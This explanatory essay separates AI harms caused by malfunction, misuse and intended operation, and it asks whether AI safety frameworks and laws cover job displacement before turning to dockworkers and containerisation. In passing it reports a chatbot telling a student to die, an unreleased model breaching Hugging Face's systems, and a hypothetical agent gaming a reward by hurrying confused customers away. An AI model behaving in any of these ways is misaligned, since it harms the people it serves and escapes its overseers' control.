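# Harms from AI that works as intended and harms from AI that malfunctions

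## What does it mean for AI to do harm while working as intended?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can hurt people when they break down, when someone uses them to do harm, or when they work as intended. *Harm from intended operation* is harm that occurs while a system does what its developer (the organisation that built it) and its deployer (the firm or public body that uses it) intended, and that repairing the system would not prevent. The most familiar case is *displacement*, the loss of a job or livelihood because a machine or program now does the work.

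Surveys of AI risk often put such harm in a broader category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. In this scheme, one risk can fall into several categories. Safety frameworks are the company policies and laws that name dangerous capabilities or risks and set out what must be done about them. They deal mainly with misuse and malfunction.

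### A call centre closes

Suppose an insurer buys an AI agent that looks up customers' policies and answers their messages. The agent answers correctly and breaks no rules, and customers like it about as well as the staff who used to answer. After eight months the insurer closes its call centre and dismisses 300 staff, some of whom live in a town with few other employers and stay out of work for a long time.

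The insurer is invented, but companies have made similar decisions. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles: "I need less heads." *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (Moon, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing company made those cuts in favour of AI. Cuts at individual firms do not show what is happening to call-centre work as a whole. Rogelberg says overseas employment is still growing fast, while Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

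Suppose the agent instead misreads a clause and grants refunds to customers who have no right to them. This is a *malfunction*, behaviour that neither the developer nor the deployer intended. Malfunction includes *misalignment*, where an AI system pursues aims or follows rules other than those its developers meant it to have. If the agent works as intended but a fraud ring uses it to push through hundreds of forged claims, the harm comes from *misuse*, the use of a working system by someone who means to do harm.

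Two questions separate these cases: whether a perfect repair of the system would have prevented the harm, and whether removing a bad actor would have. Repair would have prevented the false refunds, and removing the fraud ring would have prevented the forged claims. Neither would have prevented the harm to the 300 staff. No bad actor was involved, and a better agent would, if anything, have led the centre to close sooner.

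"Repair" here must mean only bringing the system into line with what its developer and deployer wanted from it. Changing an agent to pass every difficult call to a human, so that half the staff kept their jobs, would not be a repair, because it would make a different product with a different aim. If every redesign counted as a repair, the repair test would be useless for telling these harms apart, since some redesign could prevent almost any harm.

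The test also applies to each harm separately, since a single system can cause several. In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, Karpf distinguishes the harm a technology does by working as advertised on a larger scale from the harm it does by working worse than advertised, and warns against confusing the two. He describes a student who thought the data company Palantir was evil and also thought its models were poor. These are separate criticisms that call for different remedies. Similarly, an insurer might well replace its call centre with an AI agent that answers badly. A malfunction harms the customers who get wrong answers, but fixing the agent would not bring back the call centre jobs.

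### Whose intention counts

Several parties have a stake in any AI system, and they want different things from it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives an example close to the one above. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI is the developer, the insurance company is the deployer and the company's customers are the users. This list leaves out the call-centre staff, who lose the most.

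*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) calls anyone affected by the use of a system an "AI subject", and the organisation that provides or deploys it an "AI actor". Two of its cases, both from November 2024 and both involving Google's parent company Alphabet, show why the distinction matters. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, which nobody at Google wanted. In the other, Google changed how its search engine ranks pages, and independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic. The new ranking may have done exactly what Google's engineers intended, but the loss was disastrous for the outlets either way.

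The repair test uses the intentions of the developer and the deployer, because they decide what the system is for, and "repair" only makes sense relative to a purpose. If the wishes of everyone affected counted too, every unwelcome result would be a malfunction, and the test could not separate harms from malfunction from harms that occur when a system works as intended. The drawback is that the classification doesn't settle whether a harm is acceptable, since a harm that the developer and deployer fully intend can still be an injustice to other people.

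A developer and a deployer can also intend different uses for the same system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing the system to cause harm that the developer did not want. Suppose a developer sells an agent as an aid for call-centre staff, and an insurer buys it to replace them. The insurer doesn't want to hurt anyone, so this is hardly misuse, and both parties are satisfied with the agent's answers. The call centre closes because of the insurer's plan, and the deployer's plan is usually what matters when workers are displaced.

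Outside observers often find intent hard to establish. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in published documents, classified 35% of the risks as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as "other".

### Four grades of intended harm

A yes-or-no answer about intention hides a good deal. What matters more for policy is how the harm relates to the benefit that the deployer is after, and there are four possibilities:

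- *Harm as purpose.* The system exists to hurt someone, as a weapon does.
- *Harm as means.* The benefit arrives through the loss, as in labour saving.
- *Harm as foreseen side effect.* The deployer expects the loss and accepts it, but would get the benefit without it.
- *Harm in aggregate.* No single use does noticeable damage, and the damage appears only when many uses add up.

The closure of the call centre is harm as means, because the insurer saves money by no longer paying the staff. Say the 300 staff cost £9 million a year and the agent costs £2 million. Replacing the staff saves £7 million a year, but keeping them all on to do the same work would bring the total to £11 million, £2 million more than before. The harm to customers who find typing difficult and now struggle to get help is a side effect. The insurer can foresee their trouble but gains nothing from it, and could end it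 with a small telephone line while keeping nearly all of the saving.

A single insurer can't cause aggregate harm on its own. According to Revelio Labs, call centres have long given people in poorer and middle-income countries a dependable route to a formal office job. Closing one call centre wouldn't remove that route, but closing enough of them might. Such harm is often *diffuse*, spread over so many people and events that it isn't visible in any single incident.

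When people speak of AI's "intended disruption" of an industry, they usually mean harm as means. The harm is more than a side effect, because the business plan includes the smaller payroll, or the customers who leave older firms, as a gain. But it isn't the purpose either, since few founders or investors want anyone to suffer. For Benioff, needing fewer support staff was a gain, but his remark expressed no ill will towards them.

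The insurer's £7 million saving depends on cutting the 300 jobs, but it doesn't require the people who held them to end up poorer. The saving would be just as large if they all found better work the next morning, and some of it could go to them. Their hardship could therefore be reduced without giving up the benefit of automation.

Lawyers make similar distinctions by ranking what a person knew or wanted. A commenter on the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the levels as intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence and accident. By this ranking, the insurer intends the dismissals and obliquely intends the hardship. None of these levels, though, covers a harm that nobody could have foreseen from any single use.

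The repair test does not quite fit AI whose purpose is to harm. An app that makes fake sexual images of real women works as its maker and user intend, so no repair would prevent the harm, but removing either the maker or the user would. In practice, this kind of harm belongs with misuse. A weapon that a lawful army uses against lawful targets is different because its harm involves neither a malfunction nor a bad actor.

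### The last step in a causal chain

Discussion of AI risk has focused on accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that both views consider only the last step in the chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Remedies then target the same step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and its earlier steps offer more places to intervene.

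One illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies mobilised by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this pressure helped cause and widen a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. The railways worked as their builders intended, and nobody misused them.

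Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Explanations that rely on long causal chains generally have this weakness. Each added link offers another place to intervene, but is harder to prove. A claim that a technology changed everybody's incentives usually rests on weaker evidence than a claim that a machine broke.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a "structural perspective" for situations in which changing any one person would leave the risk about the same. By contrast, someone worried about misuse imagines a malicious person with different motives or no access, and someone worried about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the structural perspective to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set the snow moving. One of their examples is labour displacement, which arises where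 AI makes it more attractive to replace workers with capital. Another is nuclear deterrence. If AI helped states track one another's missiles and submarines, even a defensive government might feel pressed to strike first in a crisis.

Surroundings also influence AI systems. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. Uber's self-driving unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive at the time.

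*Structural risk* is risk that arises from how a technology changes incentives and surroundings, and that would remain if one person or system behaved differently. Shah and colleagues use nearly the same definition. Structural risk only partly overlaps with harm from intended operation. If the insurer's rivals already run the same agent and charge lower premiums, the harm is structural, because a board that refuses to close the call centre loses customers and the jobs probably go anyway. If the insurer faces no serious competition, the harm still comes from intended operation but is not structural, because one board decision would have saved the jobs. The Uber crash had structural causes, but it fails the repair test for intended operation because a working brake would have prevented it. For such reasons, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking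 at any risk, and considers it a mistake to ask what share of AI risk is "structural".

### Georgetown's six mechanisms

Hoffmann identified six mechanisms by which AI does harm from more than 200 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents. The last two columns of the table below apply the repair test and the four grades to these mechanisms.

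| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | What would have prevented it | Grade of intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Removing the developer or user, if either is a bad actor | Purpose, sometimes means |
| AI misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions | Removing the user | None |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Removing the attacker | None |
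| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results | Repair | None |
| Failures of human oversight | People and system fail as a team, often because the person does not catch an error | Repair of the system or of the supervision | Usually none |
| Integration harm | A working system has unintended consequences in its setting | Neither repair nor removal | Side effect, sometimes means |

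Harm by design covers weapons and the fake-image apps, both clear cases of harm as purpose. Hoffmann also includes online marketplaces such as Naver, Coupang and Amazon India, which allegedly tuned their search results to favour their own products. This looks more like harm as means, since the marketplace gains the sales its competitors lose.

Integration harm, which in Hoffmann's account arises when a functional system is used in a setting it doesn't fit, comes closest to harm from AI that works as intended. Chicago police adopted ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and sends officers to the sound. A 2024 evaluation found about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number. It also found that officers took longer than before to reach people who had called the emergency line, and were less likely to make an arrest. The slower emergency response is a side effect, whether or not anyone foresaw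 it, because it was not part of the system's benefit.

Hoffmann's other main example is harder to classify. Starbucks used an algorithm to match shifts to predicted store traffic. Workers' schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Hoffmann classes the harm as unintentional because the company is unlikely to have wanted to cause hardship. That is surely right about the motive, but such a system saves wages by making hours rise and fall with demand, so the varying hours count as harm used as a means. The short notice was probably a side effect, which the company could have reduced by publishing schedules earlier.

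Displacement does not fit well into any of the six mechanisms. It is not harm by design, because the insurer did not set out to hurt anyone. The closure was also not an unintended consequence of a mismatched setting, because the developer built the agent for call centres. Hoffmann acknowledges that intention is a spectrum and that some cases fall between harm by design and integration harm, and treats these as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That is a reasonable rule for coding incidents, but it tends to put harm as means in the unintentional category. Hoffmann also leaves out most aggregate harm, such as the effects of AI's energy consumption or the damage that overreliance on AI may do to education, because it rarely takes the form of separate incidents.

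### Borderline cases

The hardest case to classify is a system that meets a badly chosen target. Suppose the insurer rewards its agent for short conversations, and the agent learns to hurry confused customers away. The agent is doing what its training rewarded, but it is unclear whether that counts as working as intended.

Most technical writers would say that an AI system that does harm by pursuing a wrongly specified objective is not working as intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) counts such harm as an accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes misaligned systems as working "exactly as programmed" while pursuing goals that conflict with what people wanted. Shah and colleagues likewise count a faulty reward as a source of misalignment, provided the harm occurs for reasons the system's designers would not endorse.

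That last condition suggests we can decide by showing the designers what is happening and seeing how they respond. If the insurer is appalled and changes the reward, the behaviour was a malfunction and the change is a repair. If the insurer reads the complaints, notices that the cost per conversation has fallen and leaves the target alone, the same behaviour counts as intended operation from then on, even though the code has not changed. But the evidence about who knew what is held inside the firm, and Hoffmann observes that outsiders generally cannot see it.

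The line between misuse and intended use can also be unclear. Karpf's example of a technology that works as intended, with unexpected results, is Apple's AirTag, a small tracker for lost keys that stalkers began slipping into women's bags. By the repair test this is misuse, since removing the stalker prevents the harm. Yet the tracker does the same thing for the stalker as for the owner of the keys, and Karpf thinks Apple could have forecast the problem. A developer can sometimes reduce such harm by changing a product that was never broken. Apple later added alerts that warn people when an unfamiliar tag is moving with them, though only if they use Apple products.

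## Which of these harms do AI safety frameworks cover?

Safety frameworks require developers to do very little about harm from AI that works as intended. Most follow an if-then rule. A developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold and tests each new model against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add safeguards before release, and in some cases before developing the model further.

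Applying each framework to the same case makes them easier to compare. Suppose a developer releases a model that does routine office work accurately and cheaply, and over two years employers use it to cut five million jobs. The model stays within its instructions and is hard to misuse. Would any framework have required the developer to address the job losses, before or after release?

### OpenAI's five criteria

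OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs stronger safeguards or security. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

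OpenAI is rewriting the text, which dates from April 2025. The company announced the rewrite in August 2026, as its models approached the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing thresholds and classed Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

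Five million lost jobs could count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. If each job paid $50,000 a year, the workers would together lose $250 billion a year in wages. It is less clear whether that is "economic damage", because employers would keep much of the money, the economy as a whole might gain, and the definition doesn't specify whose losses count.

A risk must also meet four other criteria before OpenAI tracks it. One is a plausible path from the capability to the harm, which is easy to show here. Another is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. Earlier machines displaced many people, but perhaps not as quickly or cheaply, so this case might meet that criterion.

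OpenAI's requirement that a risk be "measurable" is harder to meet, because it calls for capability tests that closely track the potential for harm. A test can show that a model handles insurance claims as well as a clerk does, but how many clerks lose their jobs depends on wages, demand for insurance and what employers decide. Harm from a biological weapon also depends on human decisions, since someone has to want to build one, so the two risks differ in degree rather than in kind.

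Finally, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI explains this as harm that people feel as soon as the outcome occurs, or that is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Job losses spread over two years are hardly instantaneous, and governments can soften them with benefits, retraining or compensation. But one could argue that a dismissed clerk feels the loss on the first missed payday, and that a remedy that is feasible in principle may never reach that clerk.

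But OpenAI decides how to read its own criteria, and its second list, of "research categories" for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria, suggests a narrow reading. None of the five entries concerns employment. They are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

Manipulation is a useful comparison because it also works gradually, through many small events. After the 2025 revision, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI returned to the subject a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (EU). The framework lists "harmful manipulation" alongside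 cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release often suits it better than testing beforehand.

Neither document covers job displacement. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) placed workforce transition under "AI resilience in a changing world", not in the part on safety.

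### A threshold for replacing researchers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a looser idea of catastrophe, taking "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning. It gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. An economy in which millions of people lose their livelihoods at once might fit that description. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

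However, Anthropic ties its safeguards to thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, so the definition alone does not trigger them. It says its usage policy and research on societal impacts deal with other concerns.

The threshold for automated research is a partial exception to the usual focus on misuse and malfunction, because a model can reach it without a fault or a bad actor. Anthropic's models reach it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic worries that very fast progress in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. OpenAI has a similar threshold for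 self-improvement, which a model reaches when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

Both companies therefore already have thresholds for how far a model can do the work of their own researchers. They set these thresholds because of what faster research could lead to, not because of the effect on researchers' jobs. Once a model reaches this point, Anthropic recommends safeguards against misuse and misalignment. It says a developer should make a strong argument that no user, thief or employee could easily cause a catastrophe with the model, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own.

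A similar threshold for other occupations would be fairly easy to write. For example, it could apply to any model that could replace nine-tenths of call-centre staff at a competitive cost. It would be harder to decide what the developer should do once a model met the threshold, since better security and better alignment would not reduce the job losses.

Even for the risks its framework lists, Anthropic now promises less than it once did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that total risk depends on many developers, and that if the careful ones paused,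 those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That argument applies at least as strongly to job displacement, because an employer who cannot buy one model can usually buy another.

### Google DeepMind's reasons

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also addresses misalignment, but has no level for job displacement.

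Shah and colleagues explain most fully why a developer might concentrate on such risks. They sort severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but address only misuse and misalignment. They define a mistake as harm that an AI system causes without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on AI errors.

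Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks for different reasons. These risks form "a much bigger category", in which each risk often needs its own approach, and they are much harder for a developer to address because the remedy is often a new norm or institution. Neither reason implies that structural risks are small. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions only half of the picture and want effective governance to complement them. They also expect some of their technical work to help, because if developers learn to align a model to any target, regulators can hold models to rules that are too vague to write as code.

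This is a reasonable description of what engineers at one company can do, since they can't create unemployment insurance by changing how they train a model. Whether it justifies leaving such harms out of AI safety altogether is a separate dispute.

Displacement does not always fit into the four areas, however. When an insurer without serious competition closes its call centre, the job losses are not structural. They also do not come from misuse, misalignment or a mistake, since the insurer uses the agent as its developer intended and the agent performs well. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas are not exhaustive, but this example shows that a plain case of harm from intended operation can fall outside even the category they set aside.

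### What the laws require

Developers wrote their policies before most of the laws existed, and GovAI describes those policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Unsurprisingly, the laws cover similar risks.

SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model must also do one of a few listed things:

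- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The five million job losses do not meet any part of this definition. They come from thousands of separate business decisions, lost wages are not usually damage to property, and the model has not done any of the things on the list.

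New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered harms that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and that came from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law. Neither version would cover job losses.

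The EU AI Act could cover more of these harms. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition doesn't require a single incident, a minimum number of deaths or a bad actor, and the Act's explanatory recitals mention economic security. If only the most capable models could do the office work, a lawyer could argue that five million job losses in Europe would qualify as a systemic risk.

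In practice, the argument would have to hold under the Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they make the initial judgement about which ones to include. OpenAI addresses only the four named risks in its governance framework.

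The Act's list of high-risk uses does include some in employment, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps to decide on promotions and dismissals. It leaves out AI agents that make a job unnecessary, although they may affect the person who held that job far more.

| Framework | What brings a duty into play | Would the five million job losses? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | No |
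| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | No, unless the model also automates research |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | Critical capability levels, plus measures against misalignment | No |
| California: SB 53 | Risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident of a listed kind | No |
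| New York: RAISE Act | Much the same as California | No |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Four named risks, and any other systemic risk that the developer identifies | Arguably, but only if someone identifies it as a systemic risk |

### Why displacement keeps falling outside

Most of these frameworks focus on sudden events. That makes sense for harms that would arrive all at once, because people have to decide what to do before they see them, while slower harms leave time to respond. But a rule applied to one event at a time can miss a very large total. A thousand closures like the invented insurer's would remove 300,000 jobs and £9 billion a year in pay, but no single closure would account for more than £9 million of that.

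The thresholds also apply to individual models. This makes sense for a weapon recipe that only one model can supply, but job losses usually don't come from a single model. If five competing models can all do the same office work, the developer of any one of them can truthfully say that withholding it would have saved few jobs.

The if-then rule is also hard to apply to job displacement because it relies on tests before release, while the best evidence of displacement comes from payrolls and labour statistics, which arrive months after employers have reorganised their work. OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release shows that a framework can accommodate a risk that is tracked this way, but someone has to add the risk to the framework's list first.

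The most basic obstacle to broader coverage is the assumption, found in much of what developers publish, that a safety problem involves either a bad actor or a system out of control. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the task at external deployment as protecting "against misuse and misalignment at scale".

In *ASTRA*, an Indian framework, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) make this assumption an explicit rule by proposing that a risk belongs to AI safety if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. A biased lending model qualifies, because better training data could reduce the bias. So does a model that makes malicious deepfakes, because better guardrails could stop it. An autonomous weapon used in war does not qualify, because it is "performing exactly as designed". Aggarwal and colleagues also exclude labour-market disruption,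 which they place in a separate class of systemic risks. They consider these risks ill-defined and impossible to solve by technical means alone, but count some of them among the most existential threats that AI poses.

The framework's rule is looser than the repair test. Taken literally, it does not exclude job displacement, because redesigning an agent to leave some calls to human staff would save jobs. The framework excludes these job losses only because it has already defined safety as keeping a system within its "intended functional parameters". Anyone who rejects that definition will find the rest of the framework irrelevant.

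These obstacles overlap, so removing one would change little. If California deleted the words "single incident", the job losses would still not count, because the model would have done none of the listed acts. To cover job displacement, legislators would have to name it explicitly.

### Surveys, research agendas and databases

Surveys of AI risk have fewer of these restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists labour-market impacts first among the systemic risks, followed by risks to human autonomy. The team kept labour-market impacts when it narrowed the report's scope after 2025, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

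Page counts give a rough idea of how much attention each kind of risk receives. The chapter on risks has about 26 pages on malicious use, 13 on malfunctions and 12 on systemic risks. About five of those 12 pages, or a tenth of the whole discussion of risks, concern the labour market. That share is modest but hard to call neglect, and it partly reflects how much evidence exists on each subject.

The International AI Safety Report creates no duties and makes no specific policy recommendations, leaving governments to decide what to do. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary. A company can therefore accept all the report's findings on labour without changing its own framework.

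The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds "societal resilience" as a fourth main area of research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Resilience here means preparing society for failures and misuse, so the new area keeps the old division of risks into those two categories.

The agenda's priorities under the heading "AI agents in the economy" are confining agents to controlled environments, testing them more realistically, defending them against hidden instructions, monitoring them as they run and tracing their actions. None of these addresses job displacement. The stated concern is that doubts about reliability and security are holding back adoption. In the test case, progress on these problems would probably bring the job losses forward, because employers could trust the agents sooner.

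The agenda comes closer to covering harm from AI that works as intended when it deals with mental health. Its priorities include real-world trials of how chatbots affect users, with a gradual rollout like that of a new medicine, and ways to measure whether models reinforce harmful beliefs. A chatbot's constant agreement may be what keeps its users coming back. Such trials examine effects on people whether or not the product has a fault, and researchers could in principle study employment the same way.

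The Singapore contributors hope to influence funding, so an omission from their research agenda matters more than one from a survey. They can fairly reply that the agenda is for technical research and that labour economists already study jobs.

The AI Risk Repository, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contains 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. One subdomain covers inequality and declining job quality. These counts show how often authors have thought a risk worth listing, but not how serious it is or how much work anyone has done on it.

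The same MIT initiative runs an incident tracker, which records harm that has already happened. Software reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the scale does not capture "diffuse harms that build up across many events", and gives labour displacement as an example. Because the reports are voluntary, ordinary layoffs are even less likely to appear.

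People who use the tracker to set priorities could easily forget this warning. When chatbots encourage self-harm, the tracker records the incidents and its charts show them rising. But if a thousand insurers closed their call centres, the tracker might record a handful of the closures as minor financial losses, or none of them.

### Where the charge of neglect holds

The charge is correct about thresholds. Apart from the opening in the EU's definition, none of the frameworks in the table would require a developer to test for mass displacement, disclose an estimate of it or reduce it before releasing a model that works. Both voluntary policies and statutes omit such requirements, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published criteria or reasons that lead to this omission.

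Surveys of AI safety do cover harms from AI that works as intended. The most prominent international review has a section on labour-market impacts, and the MIT repository also includes them. Even Shah and colleagues, who leave structural risks out of their programme, acknowledge that these are a larger category than the risks they work on. Judging by the Singapore priorities for AI agents, research agendas cover harms from AI that works as intended only partly.

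The law may still cover harms that AI safety frameworks leave out. Many countries require an employer to give notice or consult staff before a mass dismissal, whatever the reason for it. When an insurer replaces its call centre with an AI agent, those duties fall on the insurer, not the agent's developer, and they usually arise after the insurer has decided to buy the agent.

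## What happened to dockworkers and port cities when container shipping succeeded?

Dockworkers faced displacement by a successful technology long before office staff did, and many could bargain over it before most of the work had gone. Container shipping carries goods in standard metal boxes, which cranes move between ships, trains and lorries. It began in the United States in 1956 and did what its builders hoped. Some dockers ended up with secure, well-paid jobs, but the docks hired far fewer new workers, and several of the world's great port districts lost their docks altogether.

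### How the box replaced the gang

Before containers, a ship's cargo was a mix of barrels, sacks, crates and coils of wire. Lorries and trains brought the goods to a warehouse near the port, where workers unloaded and counted them. When the ship arrived, dockers carried the goods to the quay and piled them onto pallets. A crane lifted each pallet into the hold, where a second crew unloaded it and stowed every item by hand, packing tightly so that nothing would shift in a storm. At the destination, more dockers reversed the process. One small ship's 5,015 tons of cargo consisted of 194,582 separate items, according to The New York Review of Books' review of *The Box*, Marc Levinson's history of the container.

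Malcom McLean, who ran a trucking business in North Carolina, wanted to avoid crowded roads by shipping trailers down the coast. The wheels wasted space, so he shipped only the trailer bodies, which he could stack. In April 1956 the Ideal-X, a converted wartime tanker, carried 58 of them from Newark to Houston. Loading loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship then cost about $5.83 a ton. On the Ideal-X it cost about $0.16, or 97% less. At those rates, loading the 5,015-ton cargo would have cost about $29,000 by hand and $800 by container.

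Ships also spent much less time in port. *All Aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2020) cites a San Francisco estimate that unloading a conventional ship took seven to ten days, whereas dockers could unload and reload a container ship within 48 hours. Shipowners could then justify much larger ships, which further cut the cost of moving each container. Theft also fell, because nobody on the quay could see or reach the cargo.

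The $0.16 covers only the loading of the ship. Workers still had to fill the containers, but they could now do it at a factory or warehouse far from the docks and outside the dockers' union. Containers eliminated some dock work and moved some to other people, which later caused bitter disputes between unions.

Under the repair test, the dockworkers' job losses count as harm from intended operation, because no fault in the containers caused them and faster cranes would have eliminated more jobs. The losses were also harm as means, since most of the saving came from paying fewer dockworkers.

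### What West Coast employers bought in 1960

Dockers on the American West Coast had long protected their jobs with work rules. Employers could not lift more than 2,100 pounds in a sling. Dockers had to take some goods off their pallets on the dock and stack them again. Eight men usually worked in the hold at each hatch.

*An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) traces the bargain to 1957, when the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, informally decided to let employers buy out these rules. High handling costs were already driving coastal cargo onto lorries and trains. The union also feared that the government would impose something worse if it resisted all change.

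The result was the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), signed by the union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented West Coast employers. It let employers change working methods, bring in labour-saving machinery and stop hiring men they did not need. It ended the repeated handling of pallets and kept the old sling limit only where the work was still done as before. It cut the minimum crew in the hold to four, with extra men for cargo moved by hand. If the two sides disagreed about the crew for a new method, the employers' number applied until the dispute procedure settled it. The union kept a ban on "speed-up", which meant an onerous workload for the individual docker and did not cover higher output from machines.

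In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, or $27.5 million, on top of $1.5 million from a 1959 contract. According to Keesling, about $3 million a year was for early retirement, death benefits and cash payments to long-serving men, and $2 million was for guaranteed pay. The guarantee promised 35 hours' pay a week if the new methods reduced the work available, but not if trade declined. Benefits would shrink in proportion if the money ran short, which capped the employers' liability. An illegal stoppage could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day.

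All of this was for men who were "fully registered" when the parties signed. A second tier, the Class B men, got work only after the registered men had taken theirs. *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* describes the B men as intimidated and underemployed, with no vote in the union and more than their share of unpleasant jobs. Its author, Boyden, is a fierce critic of Bridges, but the memorandum itself confirms that the fund excluded the B men. The fund also gave nothing to anyone who might have become a docker later.

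### The guarantee lapses as the work disappears

The 1960 guarantee never paid out, because trade grew fast enough to keep average hours above 35 a week. In 1966 the registered men shared a surplus of $13 million, receiving $1,223 each.

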